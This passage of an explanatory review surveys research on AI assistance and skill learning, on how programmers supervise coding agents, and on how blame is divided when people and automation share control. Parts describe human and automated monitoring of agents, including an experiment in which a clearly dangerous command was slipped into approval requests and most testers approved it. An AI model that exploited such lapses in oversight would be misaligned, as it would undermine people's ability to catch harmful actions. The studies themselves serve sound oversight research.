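Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 participants without AI before and after practice. The participants solved puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They took a first test of about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, and then took a second test like the first.

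During practice, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for hints. Each hint gave the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Participants were randomly assigned to the smaller or larger deduction, so any difference between these groups is better evidence of cause than the consultants' choices.

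| Group | People | Average hints requested | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | none | 1.95 | 92 s |
| Expensive hints | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 s |
| Cheap hints | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 s |

Everyone improved, but people with cheap hints seem to have improved least. The evidence for this is weak, since their gains differed from those of the group without AI only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. The difference was clearer in the final test, where the cheap-hint group placed as many objects correctly as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI.

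Good results during practice were also misleading. When Wu and colleagues used people's speed during practice to predict how well they would do on the final test, they overestimated how well people who had asked for hints would do and underestimated those who had not.

People who spent a larger share of their practice time working on a puzzle alone before asking for the first hint improved more, even after adjusting for initial ability. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter solving times in the final test. The number of hints people requested did not predict improvement after the same adjustment.

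This suggests that someone can use a lot of help and still learn if they try first. But the time people spent working alone was not randomly assigned, and the range of plausible values for this link only just excludes zero. The measure also counts anyone who never asked for a hint as working alone the whole time, including everyone in the group without AI, so it partly compares people who used hints with people who did not, rather than people who asked early with people who asked late.

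### Eight years of competitive programming

Becoming an expert takes years, so an hour of puzzles is a poor way to study it. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Each user has a rating that rises and falls with their contest results, as in chess.

Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so looked in practice records for a pattern that AI use would probably leave. Someone who pastes in AI-written solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao compared this pattern with two measures of skill.

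One measure was the change in Codeforces ratings after the release of ChatGPT. Among 5,283 active users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with an 18-point smaller gain, about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. Among the 1,407 users who had reached the finals of one of those contests, the pattern had no clear relation to ratings.

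The other measure was the score at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three compete in person without AI. On this measure, the relation was reversed for contestants who had entered competitive programming after GitHub Copilot launched in 2021. Their teams solved about 0.12 more problems, on an average of 4.8, for each standard deviation that their practice had moved towards the AI-like pattern. This estimate comes from only 67 contestants and could be due to chance, although its difference from the estimate for contestants who started before 2019 was statistically significant.

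Yao attributes both results to differences in how programmers use AI. Some let it replace their practice, while others use it to practise better. Contests that ban AI filter out the first group in their qualifying rounds, so only the second group reaches the finals.

The explanation is plausible, but several of Yao's checks make it less convincing. The practice pattern did not change suddenly when Copilot or ChatGPT came out. At the same stage of their careers, users who started after Copilot were no better at solving the easiest problems on the first try than those who started before 2019. They were ahead mainly on harder problems, although AI should help most with easy ones. Ordinary users whose practice moved towards the pattern did not gain less than others. The pattern may partly reflect something other than AI, so the study deserves less weight than its size suggests.

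### Does learning depend on who does the reasoning?

All four studies fit the idea that people learn from the reasoning they do themselves, whether they divide the work with the machine or blend it. If that is right, each design should teach people who work through the problem and fail to teach people who leave this to the machine. The programmers and consultants provide an example of each combination:

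| | Person works through the problem | Machine works through it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Centaurs reported gains in business analysis; programmers who asked only about concepts scored 65% | Self-automators reported no gains; programmers who had the AI write all the code scored 39% |
| Blended | Programmers who asked for code with explanations scored 68% | Programmers who had the AI check and fix their code repeatedly scored 24% |

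The outcomes differ much more between the columns than between the rows. The cyborgs also fit the idea, since they learned what they practised, which was directing an AI. But everyone in the table chose their own way of working instead of being randomly assigned to divided or blended work, so the comparison between the designs is an inference.

Randomised trials offer some support for the idea that people learn more when they do more of the reasoning themselves. In the mathematics trial, the version that gave hints left more of the reasoning to the students and avoided the loss in the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another trial, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. The AI evaluated and guided them but left them the practice, which was the part they wanted to learn, and they improved by about one standard deviation on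 most measures. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also points out that the trials it reviews randomised the kind of help people got, not how much they reasoned. It is plausible that better help leads people to reason more and therefore learn more, but the trials did not test this directly.

Chess provides a similar example over a longer period. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) in which players who trained with chess computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with the gains mostly among weaker players. The players still had to find every move themselves, because the computer only replaced their opponent.

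Effort without reasoning does not seem to be enough to learn a new skill. In the Trio experiment, nine programmers pasted in the AI's code and nine others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz.

Other results suggest that people don't learn only by solving problems themselves. The two programmers who scored 86% let the AI write the code first and studied it afterwards. Yao also mentions call-centre workers who handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before getting it, though they had more experience by then. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from 2023 in which a code generator helped children aged 10 to 17 complete and remember more, without harming their later work by hand.

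People can evidently learn from a finished answer, as students do from worked examples. The idea therefore needs to be looser: people must work through the reasoning at some point, but they don't have to come up with it themselves. This version fits more of the evidence but is harder to disprove, because we could claim that anyone who learned must have thought about the answer. A fair test has to measure thinking separately from learning. Wu and colleagues did this by timing how long people worked alone, and found only a weak link between that time and learning.

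How much people learn while working with AI also depends on what they already know. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafts while they used it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. A senior lawyer can see why a draft is good or bad, while a junior may not know what to look for. Telling beginners to think for themselves may not help much unless someone also teaches them enough to do it.

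Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents than from their chat assistant, because a programmer who uses an agent needs to ask fewer questions, but they did not test this. Their results also suggest that asking questions is not enough to learn, since the programmers who kept asking the AI to check and fix their code had the lowest scores.

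## What changes when programmers hand whole tasks to an AI agent?

A copilot drafts code, and the programmer fits it into the program, runs it and finds out what went wrong. A coding agent does most of that itself. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent's language model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a test, receives the outcome and picks the next one, until it treats the task as complete. The programmer writes less and checks more, so Bainbridge's worry about turning operators into monitors now applies to programmers too.

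### The same bug with a copilot and with an agent

Astropy, a Python package for astronomers, had a bug in the part that reads a certain kind of data file. The files contain commands such as "READ SERR 1 2", and the package crashed if someone had typed them in lower case. Fixing this takes the same steps with either tool, but different parties do them:

| Step | With a copilot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
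| Plan | Programmer finds the faulty file and chooses a fix, perhaps after asking the copilot | Programmer describes the fault; agent finds the file and chooses a fix |
| Set up | Programmer installs the right version of Python and other packages | Agent installs them |
| Write | Copilot drafts a change; programmer accepts, edits or rejects it | Agent edits the files |
| Run and test | Programmer runs the code and pastes any error message into the chat | Agent runs the code, reads the error message and tries again |
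| Approve | Programmer, change by change | Programmer, at the end |

A programmer and a copilot work on each change together, so control is blended. When the programmer hands a whole task to an agent, control is partitioned, because the programmer sets the task and judges the result while the agent does everything in between. If the programmer also watches the agent work, this is supervised partition.

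Many agents keep some blended control by waiting for the programmer to approve a command before running it (level 5 on the scale in section 1). Without such prompts, the machine decides whether to run a command. Anthropic's coding agent has worked this way by default on several plans since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check blocks commands that look dangerous and lets the rest through.

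### A direct comparison from 2025

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (*Code with Me or for Me*, 2025) tested both kinds of tool with 20 students. All used GitHub Copilot at least weekly, and none had used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order, working on the same type of problem both times. Some collected and analysed data from the web, some added a feature to a large existing program, and some fixed a bug such as the one in Astropy. Chen and colleagues picked problems based on ones that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

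The students solved 25% of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Nobody solved either of the data analysis problems without the agent. Much of the effort saved was on routine work. One student needed about eight minutes to set up the software with Copilot, while hardly anyone had to mention this step to the agent.

Students who reached a correct solution spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Chen and colleagues did not count the time during which the agent was working, which would raise its average to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore halves the programmer's time only if they do something else for the remaining 15 minutes, and they then have to find any mistakes afterwards. A programmer who watches the whole time saves no time. These averages come from only about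 5 successful students with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

Many students had trouble following what the agent had done. One asked it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. In a survey afterwards, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this result could be due to chance. Students reported less mental effort with the agent and felt it let them do things they could not do before, but they tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

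This study compares blended and partitioned work directly, but with different tools. The agent could browse the web and run code by itself, while only Copilot let students choose among several language models. Part of the gain may come from the agent's abilities rather than from how it and the student divided the work.

### How far agents have come

The study dates from April and May 2025, and agents can now take on far larger tasks. The Decoder cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic has since released models built for longer work. The company reports that its customer Nuro has agents do research overnight and have finished changes ready for review by morning.

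Longer tasks produce more code than one person can read. Suppose an agent takes ten days to rewrite a program of 500,000 lines in another programming language. A supervisor reading for eight hours a day would have to read about 100 lines a minute to see each line once. Even so, a rewrite is easier to check than most programming, including a new product of the same size, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

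Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction from a person set off about ten actions by the agent. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the decisions, but they suggest a fairly clear partition between planning and execution.

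Records from shared projects show a similar division. Chung (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant*, analysed 29,585 pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must approve before they are added to the main program. With three of the five tools studied, agents started at least 96% of the work. People still gave almost all the final approvals.

### From writing code to supervising it

This change began before most programmers had agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, 95 of whom answered both. Most used Copilot or ChatGPT.

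By the second questionnaire, 82% of respondents said that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Few reported a matching increase in code review, which averaged 3.15 on a scale where 3 means no change. But among people who answered both times, the balance had shifted clearly from creating code towards checking it.

Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not count checking AI suggestions as "review" or "testing". They propose the term *supervisory engineering work* for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. This is more than code review because directing happens before there is any code to read. An engineer has to state the aim, supply the background and rephrase the request if the AI misunderstands it.

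Both times, 84% said AI made them more productive, but the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback while working rose from 14% to 27%. People can misjudge their own productivity. In an earlier randomised trial that Vella and Blincoe cite, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had saved 20% of their time. The survey also left out people who had given up on AI, so it probably makes the experience look better than it was.

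In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects. They started from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines such as aircraft autopilots, in which people plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor the machine, intervene, and learn from the result. With coding agents, planning and teaching often merged because a plan in ordinary language already served as the instruction.

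The developers also distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting for it. Some left it alone and planned the next task, and one said they might watch YouTube. Leaving the agent alone saves time, but the supervisor often sees only the finished work. When reviewing that work, developers either told the agent what to change or fixed the code themselves, usually because the fix was small.

Knowing how to program may matter less for this work than knowing what the program has to do. Anthropic found that sessions that produced code ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 34% of the time for people in software and related jobs and 29% of the time for everyone else. Expertise in the particular task made a larger difference. Across all sessions, the rate was 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. But a session could count as a success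 despite errors that neither the tests nor the user noticed.

### Understanding and owning the code

A programmer learns how a function works while writing it, but has to read the code to understand a function that an agent wrote. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) compared this to reading someone else's handwriting. The amount of code made it harder. Others said they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed unrelated parts.

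Of the 21 experienced users that *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the program. These concerns are connected, since a reviewer who no longer knows how the parts fit together is less likely to notice that a change in one part breaks another. Shen and Tamkin also found that programmers who used AI learned less about debugging, which adds to the concern.

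In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half said they sometimes let code through without fully understanding it, to save the time a rewrite would cost. Some (46%) worried that they would have to answer for code that was partly unclear to them or had stopped feeling like their own. Most (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the supervision activities listed in the survey very or extremely demanding.

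Developers have ways to maintain their understanding of the code. In online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, some said they read the code while the agent was working, and others said they wrote the difficult parts themselves. One gave the agent an outline of the program's logic to fill in, partly to make sure they knew the design. These methods leave programmers with more of the work, so the agent saves them less time.

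Agents can also hide a lack of understanding from colleagues. Xing, Feng and colleagues (*Mentorship, Interrupted*, 2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in a Google programme that introduces newcomers to open-source software. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the code they submitted, but code that passes its tests no longer shows that the newcomer understands it. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, the answer was also AI-generated. The study found that rules requiring contributors to understand their code were easier to enforce than bans on AI-written code, because mentors could ask people to explain their work but struggled to prove whether AI had written it.

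### How closely do people check?

Programmers vary widely in how much of an agent's code they read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one developer who still reviews every line and another, Peter Steinberger, who says "most code I don't read". Steinberger watches the agent's output as it appears and tries out the program. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has run about 100 agents at once on a single program. He later joined OpenAI, which makes the agents he used, so his account may be more enthusiastic than most.

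In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code. People were less careful with the agent's actions than with its code. 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Even among those who reviewed code carefully, 61% did this. These approvals matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

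Knowing about the danger did not seem to make people more careful. Of the people who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, and the researchers could not distinguish these approvals from careless ones in their survey.

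Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they were, the company had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise. During the exercise, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

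Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict that decline, since the testers had to approve one harmless request after another. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the company's decision to stop asking users for approval by default.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People rejected only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect people to have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the automated check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A full comparison would also count how many harmless commands people and the automated check each block, since a check that blocks everything would score 100% on this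 test.

People pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Part of the difference may be that more plans need changing. But the pattern fits the preferences reported in *Hedwig*, where 11 of 21 users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

Experienced users often interrupt the agent rather than approve its actions. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, summarised by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The most experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have given the agent harder tasks. But people can interrupt only when they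 notice a problem.

### Errors that look like success

Some errors have no signs that a reviewer could notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, with a comment that pointed out the problem, and passed the checks but contained a hidden error in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

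They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the team had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The problem was not that they did nothing:

| What participants did | Tasks with a hidden error |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
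| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. Much of the checking was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. People who had used AI agents more did no better. If this holds more widely, practice at delegating doesn't replace the programming knowledge that a reviewer needs.

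People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task that visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The pattern resembles the over-reliance of drivers whose automation has been working well. Four of the six tasks in the study contained an error, whereas a reviewer in everyday programming may see many correct changes in a row. The study may therefore overestimate how many hidden errors people catch at work, though working programmers also know their own programs better and have more to lose if they miss an error.

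### What automated tests can take over

Tests suit the repetitive part of review because they run the same way after every correction, while a person who has already read a change three times will probably read it less carefully the fourth time. This would help with the repeated reviews that developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained about. Tests also make long unattended runs possible, because the agent can find and fix many of its own errors before anyone looks at the code.

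But passing tests can make people stop checking too early. One participant in the hidden-error study assumed the solution was correct because it had passed the tests and the required checks. Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement separately and found the error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 38% said they relied on automated tests to review agents' code, while 63% said they compared the output with the requirements.

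That comparison is the hardest part to automate. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65% of respondents, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Software can detect many dangerous commands without a description of what the programmer wants, but it can't check a requirement that nobody has specified.

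Letting the agent write the tests does not solve this, because it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. One of the hidden errors was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. An agent that had misread the rule could write a test that passes only if refunds are ignored, which the program would pass. To catch the error, someone has to realise that a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero.

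## After an error, can anyone tell who caused it?

Suppose a company starts using the billing program with the refund error and overcharges thousands of customers. The agent wrote the faulty code and the programmer approved it. The questions of what caused the overcharging, whom people blame and who is legally liable can have different answers. People may blame the programmer for a careless review even if a careful one would also have missed the error. The company probably owes the refunds either way.

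The usual test of causation is whether the harm would still have happened without a given act. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. By this test, the harm often has more than one cause when a person and a machine work together.

### Two causes of one crash

Suppose a car needs a steering command of at least 0.5 to get round an obstacle. The person and the machine each give 0.4, and the car averages the two with equal weight, using the blending formula from section 2. The result is 0.4, so the car crashes. If the person had given 0.6, the result would have been 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the car would have cleared the obstacle. It would also have cleared the obstacle if the machine had given 0.6 and the person 0.4, so each is a cause of the crash.

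But 0.6 is more than the 0.5 needed to avoid the obstacle. If the person had given exactly 0.5, the average would have been 0.45 and the car would still have crashed. The same is true of the machine. So neither party could have prevented the crash by changing only its own command to 0.5. Whether someone counts as a cause can depend on what we think they should have done instead.

The weights can also be a cause. If the person's command is 0.6 and the machine's is 0.3, equal weights give 0.45 and the car crashes, although the person's command alone would have avoided the crash. The car would also have got past if the machine's weight had been one third or less, so the designer who set the weights contributed to the crash.

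These sums treat the two commands as independent, but a driver with a guided steering wheel reacts to the motor. The driver may give only 0.4 because the wheel is already turning and the machine seems to be responding to the obstacle. Alone, the driver might have given 0.7 and avoided it. The machine's help would then be a cause of the crash, even though the machine steered in the right direction, and an investigator could not find this by recalculating the average.

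### A supervisor who did not step in

The cause of an error is easier to find when control is partitioned and no one supervises the AI's part. If software clears a scan that shows a tumour and no radiologist looks at the scan, the radiologists did not contribute to the misreading. The hospital may have contributed by leaving that kind of scan to the software.

When a person supervises an assistant, the person's inattention may be a second cause of an error. Suppose a self-steering car drifts into a parked lorry while the driver is looking at a phone. The crash would not have happened if the car had steered correctly. Whether the driver also caused it depends on how much time there was to react. Suppose an attentive driver needs two seconds to notice and correct the drift. If the drift began four seconds before the crash, an attentive driver would have prevented it. If it began one second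 before, looking at the phone made no difference to the outcome, although the driver still neglected a duty.

The investigator also has to choose whom to compare the driver with. Drivers who have watched a reliable machine for a long time are often slow to take over, as section 5 described. If such a driver typically needs five seconds, even four seconds' notice is too short. The driver then counts as a cause only when compared with a fully attentive supervisor, rather than an ordinary one.

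### What a log can settle

Good records can answer some of these questions, but each arrangement needs different ones:

| Arrangement | Useful records | What they can settle | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided steering | Driver's and motor's torque, recorded separately | Who pushed which way, and when | How the driver would have steered without the motor |
| Supervised self-driving | Who had control, when the fault became visible, any warning, where the driver was looking | Whether an attentive driver had time to react | How attentive we can expect a supervisor to be |
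| AI advice on a scan | Radiologist's judgement before and after the advice | Whether the judgement changed after the advice | Whether a second look alone would have changed it |
| Scans divided by case | The assignment rule and who read the scan | Who misread it | Whether the rule was reasonable |
| Coding agent | Instructions, the agent's actions, test results and the reviewer's changes | At which step the error entered | Whether the reviewer should have noticed it |

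Records that show the effect of AI advice are probably the hardest to get, because the radiologist has to read the scan both before and after seeing the software's result. If the radiologist first wrote "recall" and changed it to "clear" after the software found nothing, the advice probably caused the miss. If the first judgement was already "clear", the software at most failed to prompt another look.

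### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver, and either could be a person or a machine. The paper calls this shared control, but the standby driver only watches and steps in, so the arrangement is supervised partition.

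In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake far more, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first study, the difference was about 64 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People are evidently willing to blame a machine when it alone made the mistake.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. The 786 participants in the first study rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in these stories. A machine that was the main driver received 57 points when the standby driver was a person and 68 when the standby driver was another machine, although the main driver behaved the same way in both.

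Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules may be needed instead. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size varies widely. The gap between person and machine was 17.5 points in the second study, 10.7 in the fourth and only 2.6 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants. It was 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. A gap of two or three points would probably not change many verdicts.

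These participants knew that the person had failed to act, but not how hard it would have been to act in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) designed the survey of crash blame mentioned in section 1, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, to test this. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In each story, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. One driver had been paying attention. The others had been distracted for a short or a long time, either because they chose to use the car's entertainment system or because their minds had wandered.

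Participants recognized that distraction impairs drivers, rating the distracted drivers' awareness of the situation about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's and judging them less able to avoid the crash. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible, and a driver's perceived ability had no clear effect on blame. They blamed the car and its manufacturer less than the driver, by roughly 65 and 56 points. A driver whose mind had wandered received about as much blame as one who had chosen to read the news.

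Beckers and colleagues, who include Abbink, consider this unreasonable because people's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. People may be blaming a driver who reads the news for choosing to give up some of that ability. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why participants were no more lenient towards a driver whose mind wandered, or why they also put most of the blame on the attentive driver.

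Neither experiment separates cause from blame very well. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, including legal, causal and moral. Someone who gives the driver 80 points may mean that the driver could have prevented the crash, or only that the driver had promised to watch the road.

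*Impact of control authority on the drivers' perceived responsibility*, a Delft driving study, examined blended control. It varied how strongly haptic guidance enforced the machine's steering and examined whom drivers held responsible when the automation made a mistake. As the automation gained authority, drivers felt less responsible and held the automation more responsible, but only up to a point. If drivers' sense of responsibility stops declining while the guidance keeps getting stronger, they could feel responsible for a movement they could hardly resist.

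The Delft study examined drivers' feelings, while the other two examined the judgements of people who read about a crash. None of them compared blame for the same crash under blended and partitioned control, so they can't show which design leads to fairer judgements.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This may be happening in these crashes. Elish calls it a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

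One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control at a difficult moment. Elish objects to accounts that treat the crash mainly as pilot error.

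The experiment by Beckers and colleagues supports this idea best, because people kept blaming the driver even when they recognised the driver was less able to respond. The stories by Awad and colleagues support it less clearly. The person deserved some of the blame when both drivers had made a mistake, and people blamed the machine when only the machine had made one. Participants also rated each driver separately, so a lower rating for the machine does not mean that they shifted the blame to the person.

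A person probably has to appear to have been in control before they can become a moral crumple zone. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted the blame to a fully automated car or its maker when the occupant had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it.

The first fatal collision between an automated test car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, shows how hard the idea is to apply in practice. Neither Uber's car nor its backup driver braked in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This looks like Elish's pattern of a person taking the blame for a machine, except that the driver was not simply blameless, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone.

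### Radiologists before a mock jury

A radiologist who takes advice from AI still makes the diagnosis, and a patient may sue over a missed disease. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in 2025, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in such a case. The radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share of participants who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

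| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The case against the radiologist was stronger when the AI was right, and not clearly weaker when the AI made the same mistake. Doctors who know this may accept an AI's advice even when they think it is wrong, because rejecting it is riskier in court. That would increase automation bias and lead to more needless tests.

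The risk was smaller when participants learned how often the AI raises false alarms. The share who sided with the patient fell from 73% to 49% in the brain-bleed case, but only from 79% to 73% in the cancer case. The false-alarm rate is relevant because a doctor has better reason to reject an alarm from software that is often wrong.

In a later experiment by the same team, the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of participants found against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with about 53% for one who had read it both before and after seeing the result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were presumably judging how careful the radiologist had been.

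Both experiments compare ways of using advice under blended control. They don't show how a jury would treat a hospital that let software clear the scan alone. The participants also read short summaries and did not have to reach a verdict with other jurors.

### The Autopilot verdict

In 2025, a jury had to divide the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend.

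The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla must pay its share of the compensation, more than $42 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company's conduct, so the large total does not mean the jury considered Tesla mainly responsible.

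The percentages are a judgement about fault and could not have been calculated from any log. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a car without certain safeguards, each was fully a cause under the but-for test. But the court has to divide the compensation, so the jury's shares must add up to 100%.

The plaintiffs argued that three additional technologies would have helped. They are listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla:

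- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, which would have kept it off on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The brief replies that these technologies were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause other collisions. It also says that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features. If so, he was controlling part of the car's movement himself as well as failing to supervise it. But that does not settle whether a camera could have made him look up earlier.

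The plaintiffs also relied on how Tesla had described its product. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told CBT News that the verdict reflected shared responsibility but stressed that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video, later revealed to have been staged, with a message that the person in the driver's seat is "only there for legal reasons". That role is close to Elish's description of a moral crumple zone.

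The verdict partly fits the experiments on blame, because the driver received twice Tesla's share. But a third of the fault is a lot for a manufacturer whose customer was looking for a phone. The jurors had seen internal company evidence, while participants in the blame experiments read only a few lines about a crash. In the study by Beckers and colleagues, people who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings in their comments also held it more responsible. One verdict can't show how juries usually decide, but it suggests that evidence about the design matters.

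The two sides also disputed access to the car's records, and the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding crash data. If a manufacturer controls the log, an injured person may not be able to show what the machine did, even if the machine recorded it.

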